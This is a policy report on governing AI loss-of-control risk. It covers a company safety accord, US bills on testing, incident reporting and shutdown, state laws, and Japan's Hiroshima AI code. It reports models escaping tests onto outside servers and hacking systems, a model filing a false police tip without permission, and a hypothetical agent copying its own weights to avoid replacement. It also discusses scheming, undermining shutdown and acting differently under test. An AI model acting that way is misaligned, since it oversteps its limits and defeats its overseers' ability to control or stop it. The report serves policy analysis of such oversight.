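The internal checking team then asks why the alarm took nine hours and whether the repair works. It must also make sure the company fixes the problem. The repair closes one hole, but the accord does not settle whether the company must also correct any inclination the model may still have to exploit others. Testing for that inclination could take months, and the release is six weeks away.

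The outside evaluator examines the controls, finds that monitoring is still too slow, and advises the company to delay the release. The evaluator cannot enforce that advice, and the accord does not require it to warn the public, the government or the company whose server the model entered.

The board committee receives all these reports. It must ensure that the company fixes the problem, and its members could reasonably conclude that the release has to wait. The chief executive disagrees because a rival is about to launch a similar model.

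The chief executive could stop the release at this point but does not want to. The board could overrule the chief executive under ordinary company law, so the committee's influence depends on its support among the other directors and on who chooses them. Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who oppose him. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days and most of the directors who had removed him left.

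The accord gives the government no power to stop the release. Officials could still use other powers, such as the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June. But they would first have to learn about the escape, and the accord does not require the company to tell them.

The committee is still useful, because safety staff can report a problem to someone other than the executives who want to ship the product. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the fourth layer, such warnings should also reach directors.

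OpenAI already had a board committee for safety and security, which Christiano joined in September. His statement shows that a committee member can take loss of control very seriously. It is also a reason for caution about relying on committees, since he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wanted outsiders to judge companies by behaviour and results they could verify, and the accord does little to help them do that.

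### The Super Intelligence Force

The accord has no government office behind it, but within a week Trump had announced a task force that could take an interest in it, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the first job Trump announced for it was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

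The members are senior enough to get things done. In his June memorandum on military AI, Trump had already told the director of national intelligence, the post Clayton now holds, to help produce standard methods of testing AI for national security use. Clayton is therefore responsible for both the task force and part of the government's testing. He is well placed to learn what China is building, but his agencies have less reason to monitor an American company's training run.

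A task force of this kind has no authority of its own over private companies. To delay a model, it would have to persuade either the company or an official with the legal power to delay it.

One proposal for making companies' promises more binding is to create a *self-regulatory organisation* for AI, a private body that polices its own industry under government oversight. Clayton has relevant experience because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), which supervises one such body. This body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. An AI version could write detailed standards faster than Congress and hire people who understand the technology.

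Self-regulation of stockbrokers depends on federal law, which requires most brokers to belong to a self-regulatory organisation and lets the commission reject its rules. Without a similar law, an AI organisation could expel a company for releasing a dangerous model, but the company could keep selling it. The regular meetings that the accord calls for might grow into a self-regulatory organisation, though only Congress could make membership compulsory.

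### Is self-policing enough?

The accord's defenders can point to its speed, which is valuable when the models change every few months. The first of the summer's breaches became public in July, and the companies signed before the end of September. Biden's Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule and never finished it.

The accord also attracted signatories because it asked for little. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, so a stricter text might have drawn fewer signatures. Amodei wanted to slow development down, while Huang said at the signing that trust and innovation "are not in conflict". Zuckerberg described the accord as a start that "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

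Another argument is that responsibility should lie with those who can see the problem, and only the developer can watch a model throughout its training. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Doing so could have some practical effect even without a penalty, because American courts sometimes hold directors liable for ignoring clear warnings of serious trouble. A committee that receives regular safety reports will find it hard to claim that it wasn't warned.

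Critics doubt that such promises will survive commercial pressure. A Newsweek commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), argued that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with American boardrooms, and a poor way to regulate such a powerful technology. Some senators objected to the accord the day it was signed.

The more specific complaint is that companies choose their own auditors. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire another the next year.

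Companies listed on the stock market also choose their financial auditors, and investors still rely on the results, but most of the reason to trust those audits comes from safeguards that the accord leaves out. Congress had to strengthen the system in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed the previous year with accounts that its auditor had approved. Under the resulting law, a public board inspects audit firms, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. Listed companies must also publish their accounts. The accord copies the auditor and the independent committee from this system, but not the inspections, the penalties or the publication.

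Accountants also have centuries of practice and agreed standards for sound books. No equivalent exists for frontier models. The accord calls for an auditor "or" an evaluator, and these might do very different work. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own monitoring procedure perfectly, even if the procedure would miss a model that hides what it is doing, while an evaluator would try to find out whether the model does this.

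At least one signatory has gone beyond the minimum. Anthropic is giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, as Nolan reported.

That is a good answer to the suspicion that outside checks will always be a formality. It does not show that the accord works, because Anthropic had announced the arrangement more than two weeks before signing, and a company could probably satisfy the third layer with much less. Large American banks also have outside examiners permanently on site, but those examiners work for the government and a bank that dislikes their conclusions cannot remove them, whereas nothing in the accord would stop an AI company from removing its outsiders.

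Competition is a harder problem than the choice of auditors. In the worked example, every layer could work perfectly and the company might still release the model because a rival was about to release another. The companies could agree to wait, but antitrust law makes such an agreement between competitors risky. A government rule that applied to all of them would remove both the temptation and much of the legal risk.

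Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Biden's voluntary commitments of July 2023 set a precedent, leading to compulsory reports under an executive order three months later. But at the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). A voluntary agreement can also make a law less likely by letting politicians claim that they have already dealt with the problem. Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord a start, while Sacks treated it more as if the work were complete.

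The accord is probably worth having, especially if the board committees do their work. It is less convincing as evidence that the government treats the risk as a priority, because nearly all the new duties fall on the companies and the government gave itself no way to check whether they comply.

### The five questions

Trump's statements and the accord differ considerably on the first question. He called the fear of extinction a hoax and then signed the accord, which includes a request that companies watch for misaligned models and unintended hacking. They differ much less on the last two questions, since neither would force a company to delay anything.

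| | Trump's statements, September 2026 | The accord, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Danger named** | Losing the race to China; extinction dismissed as a "hoax" | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; poorly aligned models; models that enter other systems in unintended ways |
| **When** | Extinction is among the "things that won't happen" | No date; controls apply during training and deployment |
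| **Who is responsible** | The president; from October, also the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton | Each company's own staff, outside auditor or evaluator, and board committee |
| **What is compulsory** | Nothing | Nothing in law; Trump called it "morally binding" |
| **What yields** | Caution, to the lead over China | Not addressed; each company decides |

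## Congress: bills on superintelligence, safety reviews and shutdown

Only Congress can fill the gap the accord left, by imposing duties that companies cannot decline and a later president cannot revoke. In 2025 and 2026, members of both parties proposed such duties, some aimed directly at loss of control. None of the three main bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Two stalled in the Senate because a single senator objected.

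### The hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025 the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party heard evidence about AI from witnesses including Mark Beall, the third author of the Gladstone study, who now heads an advocacy group called The AI Policy Network. In his written statement, he said the United States was in two races with China, one for economic and military advantage and the other towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time and our own creation". He warned that superintelligent systems could destroy power grids and develop incurable viruses if they were in the wrong hands or had no guardrails.

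Beall's proposals came under three headings:

- **Protect:** stop Chinese military researchers from buying, stealing or downloading American technology.
- **Promote:** remove regulations, get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, and sell American systems abroad.
- **Prepare:** open a narrow dialogue with China on superintelligence, and perhaps agree a treaty if each side could verify what the other was doing.

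A month later, the White House adopted much of the first two proposals in its Action Plan, but not the third, and by September 2026 Trump had ruled out working with China on AI safety. The proposals are also somewhat at odds, because the same companies, chips and engineers serve both races, so a country that speeds up to win the commercial one will probably reach superintelligence sooner. Beall's evidence for the danger was mostly that eminent people fear it. He said Nobel laureates "speak in unison" about it, which overstates how much experts agree.

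Congress responded most clearly by introducing bills. Two senators introduced a bill on testing three months after the hearing, and in July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one on shutting AI systems down. Beall endorsed the second bill, saying "brakes are the reason cars go fast", according to Lieu's office.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

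Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. It covers anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a system whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of these systems, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution, which would make the threshold hard to lower as training methods improve.

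The bill before the U.S. Congress would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to give the department whatever it needs for the programme, which may include the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that failed to meet either requirement could not release the system, sell it or give outsiders access to it. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, about a week's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. A judge could impose more, but the minimum alone might not deter the largest developers.

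The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would attack each model as a sophisticated criminal might, and would look for "scheming behavior", meaning deceiving operators by, for example, hiding abilities or undermining a shutdown mechanism. The developer would get a formal report on the risks. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, and update the recommendation every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

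The bill's definition of superintelligence matters for the department's other task, helping Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. It does not determine which companies the bill covers. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, officials would have to propose ways of preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, found that phrase ominous, but officials would only draw up options, and the bill would not authorize the government to take over a company.

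Reason also overstated the bill by describing it as requiring the department's approval before deployment. A developer that cooperates fully may release its model whatever the tests find, even if they show that the model tried to disable its own off switch. As under Biden's order, the government would know about the danger but would need another law to act on it.

Another objection is that tests before release come too late. In a May opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026), Riki Parikh of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that such tests miss the dangers of models that companies use only internally. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill partly addresses this, because a company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run, so the department could ask for a model long before customers saw it. Parikh supported the bill and pointed out that no federal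 agency had authority to review a model before deployment and no statute defined what was too dangerous to release.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that as the latest action in June 2026. In September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but they do not appear to have got one.

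### Warner's AI Safety Board

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried twice in 2026 to legislate on AI risk. His July bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and required developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* puts the fine at a minimum of $100,000 a day, a tenth of the fine in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by its performance, or its potential performance after modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. This definition is close to Biden's but does not specify a number of parameters.

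In September Warner brought a different bill to the Senate floor, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions. An AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set technical standards and security controls that it could enforce. Frontier developers would have to:

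- put safety plans in place;
- give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release;
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat to national security.

The enforceable standards are the main difference from the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. If the board set a standard for how reliably operators must be able to stop a model, a developer could break the law by failing to meet it, not only by refusing to be tested.

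The 45-day wait would delay a release by less than 45 days if the company ran its own safety tests at the same time. A developer that finished a model on 1 March and gave the board access the same day could release it on 15 April. That would be only a few days later than planned if its own tests took six weeks, or a month later if they took two, though it could spend that month training its next model. The longest review under Trump's voluntary June scheme is 30 days.

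### Applying the deadlines to a false police tip

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and other press reports covered the case in October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

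The 45-day rule would have done little in this case. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, so the board would have got access at the end of August, more than ten months before the tip. Testers might have noticed that the model tended to fill in forms on real websites without permission, but only if they had thought to look for it.

Incident reporting fits the case better, but its value depends heavily on when the 30-day reporting period starts. Suppose the model sent the tip on 10 July and the company reported it on 10 September. If the period starts with the incident, the report was due on 9 August and came a month late. If it starts when the company finds out, and the company found out on 5 September, the report was due on 5 October and came on time, though the police would still have waited two months.

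A reporting deadline that runs from discovery is easier to defend in court, since a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, but it gives companies little reason to look hard. Running the deadline from the incident itself rewards good monitoring but penalizes an honest company when a failure was difficult to see. A reasonable compromise would be to start at discovery and have a separate standard, perhaps set by Warner's board, for how closely developers must monitor their models.

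The 72-hour limit would probably not have applied, because a false tip about old murders does not pose an imminent threat to national security. It would be much more likely to apply to a model that broke into a defence contractor. If the limit had applied to the false tip and had run from the time of the incident, the report would have been due on 13 July, nearly eight weeks before anyone noticed.

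### Kennedy's shutdown bill

A bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require AI companies to build an emergency shutdown button for their superintelligent models, according to Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. The press called it the "kill switch" bill, but its formal name is the AI Emergency Button Act, as the agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) notes. The AI Kill Switch Act is a separate House bill from Lieu and Moran.

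Of the three Senate bills, Kennedy's most directly addresses loss of control, but tying the duty to superintelligence could make it take effect too late. If "superintelligence" has its technical sense, a company could say that its current models do not qualify and put off designing the shutdown button until a model might be able to interfere with it. A lower threshold would let engineers practise on systems they can still control.

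A shutdown button also works only on machines the company can reach. It could cut power to a model in the company's own data centre, but not to a copy the model had made on somebody else's server, or to one a user had downloaded after the company published the weights. And if the argument about instrumental convergence is right, a very capable system would have a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. The button is still a reasonable idea, because a company that cannot stop a cooperative model could not stop one that resists.

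The House bill is more specific. It would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to contain or shut down their most powerful systems, and it would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident. But Tom's Hardware notes that the bill does not count anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach, which did the most to build support for an emergency shutdown power, began when a model escaped from a test, so the bill would apparently not have covered it.

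The government already has ways to take a model off the market, but they are clumsy. According to the same article, the export controls of 12 June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. If Congress wrote an emergency power for this purpose, it could at least specify who may invoke it, on what evidence and for how long.

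### How one senator can stop a bill

A contested bill normally goes through a committee, then a debate on the Senate floor, and usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end that debate. The House must also pass it, and the president must sign it. *Unanimous consent* lets the Senate skip its own steps. A senator asks colleagues to pass a bill at once, and it passes unless at least one senator objects.

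Kennedy asked for unanimous consent on 16 September 2026, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Warner also asked for it on 29 September, the day the companies signed the accord, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Warner promised to keep pushing but expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November elections, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

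The Senate never counted votes on either bill, so these objections are little evidence of how many senators opposed them. The requests for unanimous consent also don't show that either bill was close to passing, because senators often make such requests expecting to fail, in order to make an opponent object in public. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) called Kennedy's request a long shot. More tellingly, Kennedy himself told Fox that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to do anything.

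Both bills could still pass, but this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### The objectors' reasons and the sponsors' replies

Paul objected mainly to the procedure. He said it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor. He wanted to hear from people in the industry and debate the structure of any rules first. He also warned that acting before Congress understood the technology could kill innovation.

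Cruz said that he shared the concern about AI safety and was working on a catastrophic risk bill with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. He objected that Warner's version gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and did nothing about the growing number of different state laws. He preferred a role for "independent judges". He also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and did not want Congress to legislate hastily or without both parties.

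Anticipating objections, Warner said that he had pared the bill down as far as possible and that every senator he had spoken to thought Congress needed to act. He argued that if Congress failed on safety, it might never get to the effects on jobs or national security. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and co-sponsor, asked whether anyone trusted companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" to regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said the bill could be part of an approach that would "help us maintain control", but did not claim it was sufficient.

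Paul is right that unanimous consent is a poor way to pass a complicated law. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests that Kennedy's bill was only about a day old, and a committee would probably have noticed its timing problem. The argument about haste is weaker for Congress as a whole. Fox noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, had met technology executives three years earlier to plan legislation, and nothing came of it. On the day Cruz objected to Warner's bill, the committee he chairs had held the Hawley-Blumenthal bill for exactly a year. As chair, he was unusually well placed to arrange an open debate on compulsory testing if he wanted one.

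His point about the board's authority is stronger. An agency that writes the standards, inspects the companies and decides who has broken the rules can do a lot of damage if it is wrong or if a president misuses it. But that is a reason to add a right of appeal to a court, and Warner could accept that amendment without giving up the 45 days or the incident reports.

Negotiators had tried to write a broader bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Neither the Hawley-Blumenthal bill nor the accord goes as far as letting the government block a model because of what it might do. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between the parties had stalled by the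 end of September, and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the election.

On 23 September, Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, praised the companies' own promises after the White House meeting on 29 September but did not commit to any legislation.

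### State laws, and the attempts to override them

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting that California, New York and Illinois passed while Congress debated AI bills.

California's law of September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law includes a model evading its developer's control among the ways this could happen. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York requires similar safety frameworks from large developers and gives them 72 hours to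 report incidents. Neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

These states already have mandatory rules on loss of control, which the federal government lacks, but the rules have large gaps. For example, the false tip in Philadelphia hurt nobody and would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California.

Republicans in Washington have tried several times to limit state AI laws. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, a 2025 Senate budget bill would have required states that wanted certain federal broadband money to stop enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators from both parties voted to remove the provision before the bill passed.

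The executive branch then tried to get a similar result without Congress. The Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's AI laws when handing out AI funding. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. Some broadband money was again at stake. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these measures work only if a court strikes down the law or the state gives it up for the money.

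In 2026 members of Congress again proposed overriding state AI laws, in exchange for federal safety rules. A House draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for three years. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national rules on independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

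There is a reasonable case for one set of rules, since a model is the same in California and New York, and describing it on two different forms doesn't make it safer. But the state laws on catastrophic risk are fairly similar, so the cost of complying with all of them is probably modest for companies of this size. The order in which Congress acts matters more. Replacing the state laws with strong federal testing would protect the public better than it is protected now, but if Congress overrode them first and left the testing for later, nobody would have a legal duty to report that a model had escaped.

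### The five questions

All three Senate bills would have placed legal obligations on AI companies, and Warner's would have required a government review before every frontier release. Congress does not appear to have passed any of them, so as a body it has not given the danger the same priority as the bills' sponsors.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Warner's bill, September 2026 | Kennedy's bill, September 2026 |
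| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Danger named** | Loss of control, scheming and threats to humanity's existence, among many other harms | Safety and security incidents, including imminent threats to national security | Superintelligent models that somebody needs to stop |
| **When** | No date; testing to begin within 90 days of enactment | No date; review before each release | No date; the duty depends on superintelligence |
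| **Who is responsible** | The Secretary of Energy | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | AI companies, which must build the button |
| **What is compulsory** | Testing and disclosure, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Safety plans, 45 days' access, incident reports and the board's standards | An emergency shutdown button |
| **What yields** | Release waits until the developer cooperates, not until the model passes | Release waits at least 45 days from the start of the board's access | The model's operation, if the company presses the button |

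## Japan, 2019 to 2024: human-centred principles and the Hiroshima AI Process

The Japanese government chose voluntary safety rules years before members of Congress argued over compulsory ones. Between 2019 and 2024 it published principles for society, a summary of risks and guidelines for business. In 2023 it also led the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, wealthy democracies, in writing a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The principles and the summary do not cover AI that people cannot control. The code has one related line, on models that copy themselves or train other models.

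### The principles of 2019

Japan introduced principles for AI development at a meeting of G7 ministers in April 2016, according to its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. This was six months before the Obama White House published its report. The ministry followed with draft guidelines for AI research in July 2017 (CSIS, 2025). In one of the draft's principles, it asked developers to pay attention to whether people could control their systems.

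The government's next statement, the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, was broader. A council of academics, executives and others drew it up, and the government adopted it in March 2019. The council started from three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The document's seven principles concern putting people first, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness and transparency, and innovation.

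The opening sentence mentions dangers to "the survival of humankind", but its examples are environmental problems, economic disparity and the depletion of resources. The council considered AI a key technology for rescuing society from these problems.

Two passages come fairly close to the question of control. The council opposed a society in which people depend too much on AI, or in which "AI is used to control human behavior", though in the latter case the controller is whoever uses the AI. The council also warned that AI cannot always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks, and advised against relying on a few types of it. That is good advice whatever one thinks about superintelligence, because if every hospital used the same diagnostic system, one flaw could affect all of them.

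The principles do not mention the possibility that an AI system could work against its operators. The council treated AI as a tool, which was a reasonable description of AI in 2019, but the White House committee had at least discussed that possibility in 2016.

The council wanted countries to share their results "in a non-regulatory, non-binding framework" and told the government to reform regulations that held AI back. Japan kept to this approach for the next five years.

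### The seven risks of May 2023

ChatGPT's success prompted the government to set up a new council of outside experts under Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo. On 26 May 2023 its eight members published the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*. They listed seven concerns, in this order:

1. leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal information;
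2. easier and more sophisticated crime;
3. disinformation that destabilises society;
4. more sophisticated cyberattacks;
5. the use of generative AI in schools;
6. copyright infringement;
7. unemployment.

The list does not include loss of control. The full Japanese text, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), recommends research on how to control generative AI, but it does so in the passage on crime, to stop models from helping people commit fraud or make weapons. An annex on debates abroad mentions the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The council noted that well-known researchers had signed the letter, but did not discuss whether they were right. Four days after the council's text appeared, the heads of three leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction.

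The omission matters more than most because the council said it had described a broad range of the risks conceivable at the time. But its members were writing quickly and mainly about generative AI, and they advised the government to keep looking for future risks with the help of experts and other countries.

The council also worried about using too little AI. It warned that Japan might fall behind in productivity, lose access to foreign AI services, and add to its digital trade deficit of about 4 trillion yen. It also argued that a country with no part in developing AI may struggle to understand its technical risks. The council was optimistic about public attitudes, and counted Doraemon and Astro Boy, two friendly fictional robots, among the nation's intangible assets.

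### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, and at the Hiroshima summit that May the leaders agreed to start talks on generative AI. On 30 October they announced eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct, according to The National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 the same day. In December G7 ministers adopted a wider framework that included principles for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI.

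The guiding principles are short statements of what developers should do. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* expands them into eleven actions:

1. Find, assess and reduce risks before and after release.
2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish what systems can and cannot do.
4. Share information about risks and incidents.
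5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
6. Protect model weights and other assets from theft and insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, where feasible.
8. Give priority to research on safety and security.
9. Give priority to AI for problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help develop technical standards.
11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property.

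Under the first action, the G7 listed seven risks for developers to consider "as appropriate" when they test their systems. The first three are weapons, cyberattacks, and threats to health and safety. The fourth is "models of making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The last three are bias and privacy, threats to democracy, and chain reactions.

The fourth item combines two problems. A model that copies itself could survive a shutdown, and a model that trains other models could pass its faults on to them. AI companies also deliberately use models to help train other models, so a tester needs to know whether anyone authorised the training. The G7 did not define either problem or explain why it is dangerous.

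Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* called the code a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence. That seems too strong, because computer worms also copy themselves, and people can want protection from them without fearing extinction. The widest harm on the G7's list is a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Biden's order also has a clause on evading human control through deception, and the code has no equivalent.

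### Carrying out the first action

Suppose a company in Osaka is building an AI agent to manage customers' servers. Its testers run the agent in an isolated network where it can find the engineers' plan to replace it. In 6 of 200 trials, the agent copies its own weights to a spare machine.

The company now has to reduce the risk. It can block the agent's access to its weights, which makes copying much harder, and retrain the agent to stop trying. These measures need separate tests, because an agent that still tends to copy itself might find another route. In 200 new trials, with access to the weights restored for the test, the agent makes no copies.

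That result is encouraging, but it does not prove that the true rate is zero. If the agent copied itself in a fraction *p* of such situations, the chance of seeing no copies in 200 independent trials would be:

(1 − *p*)<sup>200</sup>

This equals 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, so by the usual statistical standard the company can rule out only rates above about 1.5%. If customers' agents met similar situations 1,000 times a month, they could still make up to 15 attempts. The company also learns little from the trials if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. The code calls for testing at several points, especially before release, but lets the company decide the number of trials and the acceptable rate.

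The company should then document its tests, publish a report of the results and share information about dangerous abilities with other developers and public authorities. It can also report through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to develop ways to monitor voluntary use of the code (*Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). The reporting framework opened in February 2025, and the OECD announced a second version in May 2026 (OECD, 2026).

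The new questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, gives the company several places to describe this work. It can:

- tick a box to show that it requires extra safeguards when a model reaches a threshold such as "dangerous advanced autonomy capabilities";
- explain when it considers a severe risk "unreasonable";
- state whether outsiders, including a national AI safety institute, took part in testing;
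- describe who decides on release and what evidence they need;
- list its controls on agents, such as limits on their actions and ways for people to interrupt them.

But none of the questions about risk and security mentions self-replication, and neither does any question in the first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. The company could answer them all truthfully without disclosing the six copies. Leaving the copies out would go against the code's third and fourth actions, but someone reading the form could not tell that anything was missing.

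### Who reports, and what nobody checks

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, as did the Japanese companies NEC, Fujitsu, NTT, KDDI, Hitachi and Rakuten. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* also lists Google in the first wave. Many of the other reporting organisations are far from the frontier of AI development, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea.

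Neither Meta nor xAI reported in 2025, and no Chinese company has reported in either year. The Japanese companies SoftBank and Preferred Networks reported in April 2025 and pledged to use the new version, but had not done so by 19 November 2026, although organisations are supposed to report every year.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. They may remove an organisation from the list of participants if its report is found to be inaccurate or its conduct does not match the report, but someone else would usually have to discover the problem. In the Osaka company's case, the discovery would probably come from a whistleblower or an escaped copy of its AI.

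Even accurate reports can be hard to use. Most answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) direct readers to the company's website. The website has detailed material on Anthropic's models, but the company can change it later, which makes it harder to establish what Anthropic was doing when it reported.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studied the first 24 reports and found this problem to be common. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and about a third relied heavily on links. Most companies did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. The researchers still saw value in reporting, because writing a report can help a company find gaps in its own procedures. OECD (2025) found that larger technology companies tended to have more advanced ways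 of assessing risks to society as a whole.

Companies in the Hiroshima process publish reports that nobody checks, while signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to outside checks but did not commit to publishing the results. A company that accepted outside checks and published the results would be much easier to trust.

### The 2024 guidelines for business

The code was international, so the Japanese government also had to tell domestic companies what it expected of them. In an early draft of its guidelines, the government dealt mostly with ordinary problems. The Japan Times (2023) reported that it asked companies to reduce overreliance on AI, avoid biased training data and keep records in case something went wrong. PYMNTS's *Japan Tells Domestic Tech Sector to Prioritize ‘Human-Centric’ AI Growth* described ten principles, including a focus on human beings.

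Two ministries published the final *AI Guidelines for Business* in April 2024, replacing separate guidelines for developers and users. The new guidelines divide businesses into developers, providers and business users. Under them, any business that deals with advanced AI should follow the Hiroshima principles, and developers of advanced AI should also follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, but there is no penalty for not doing so.

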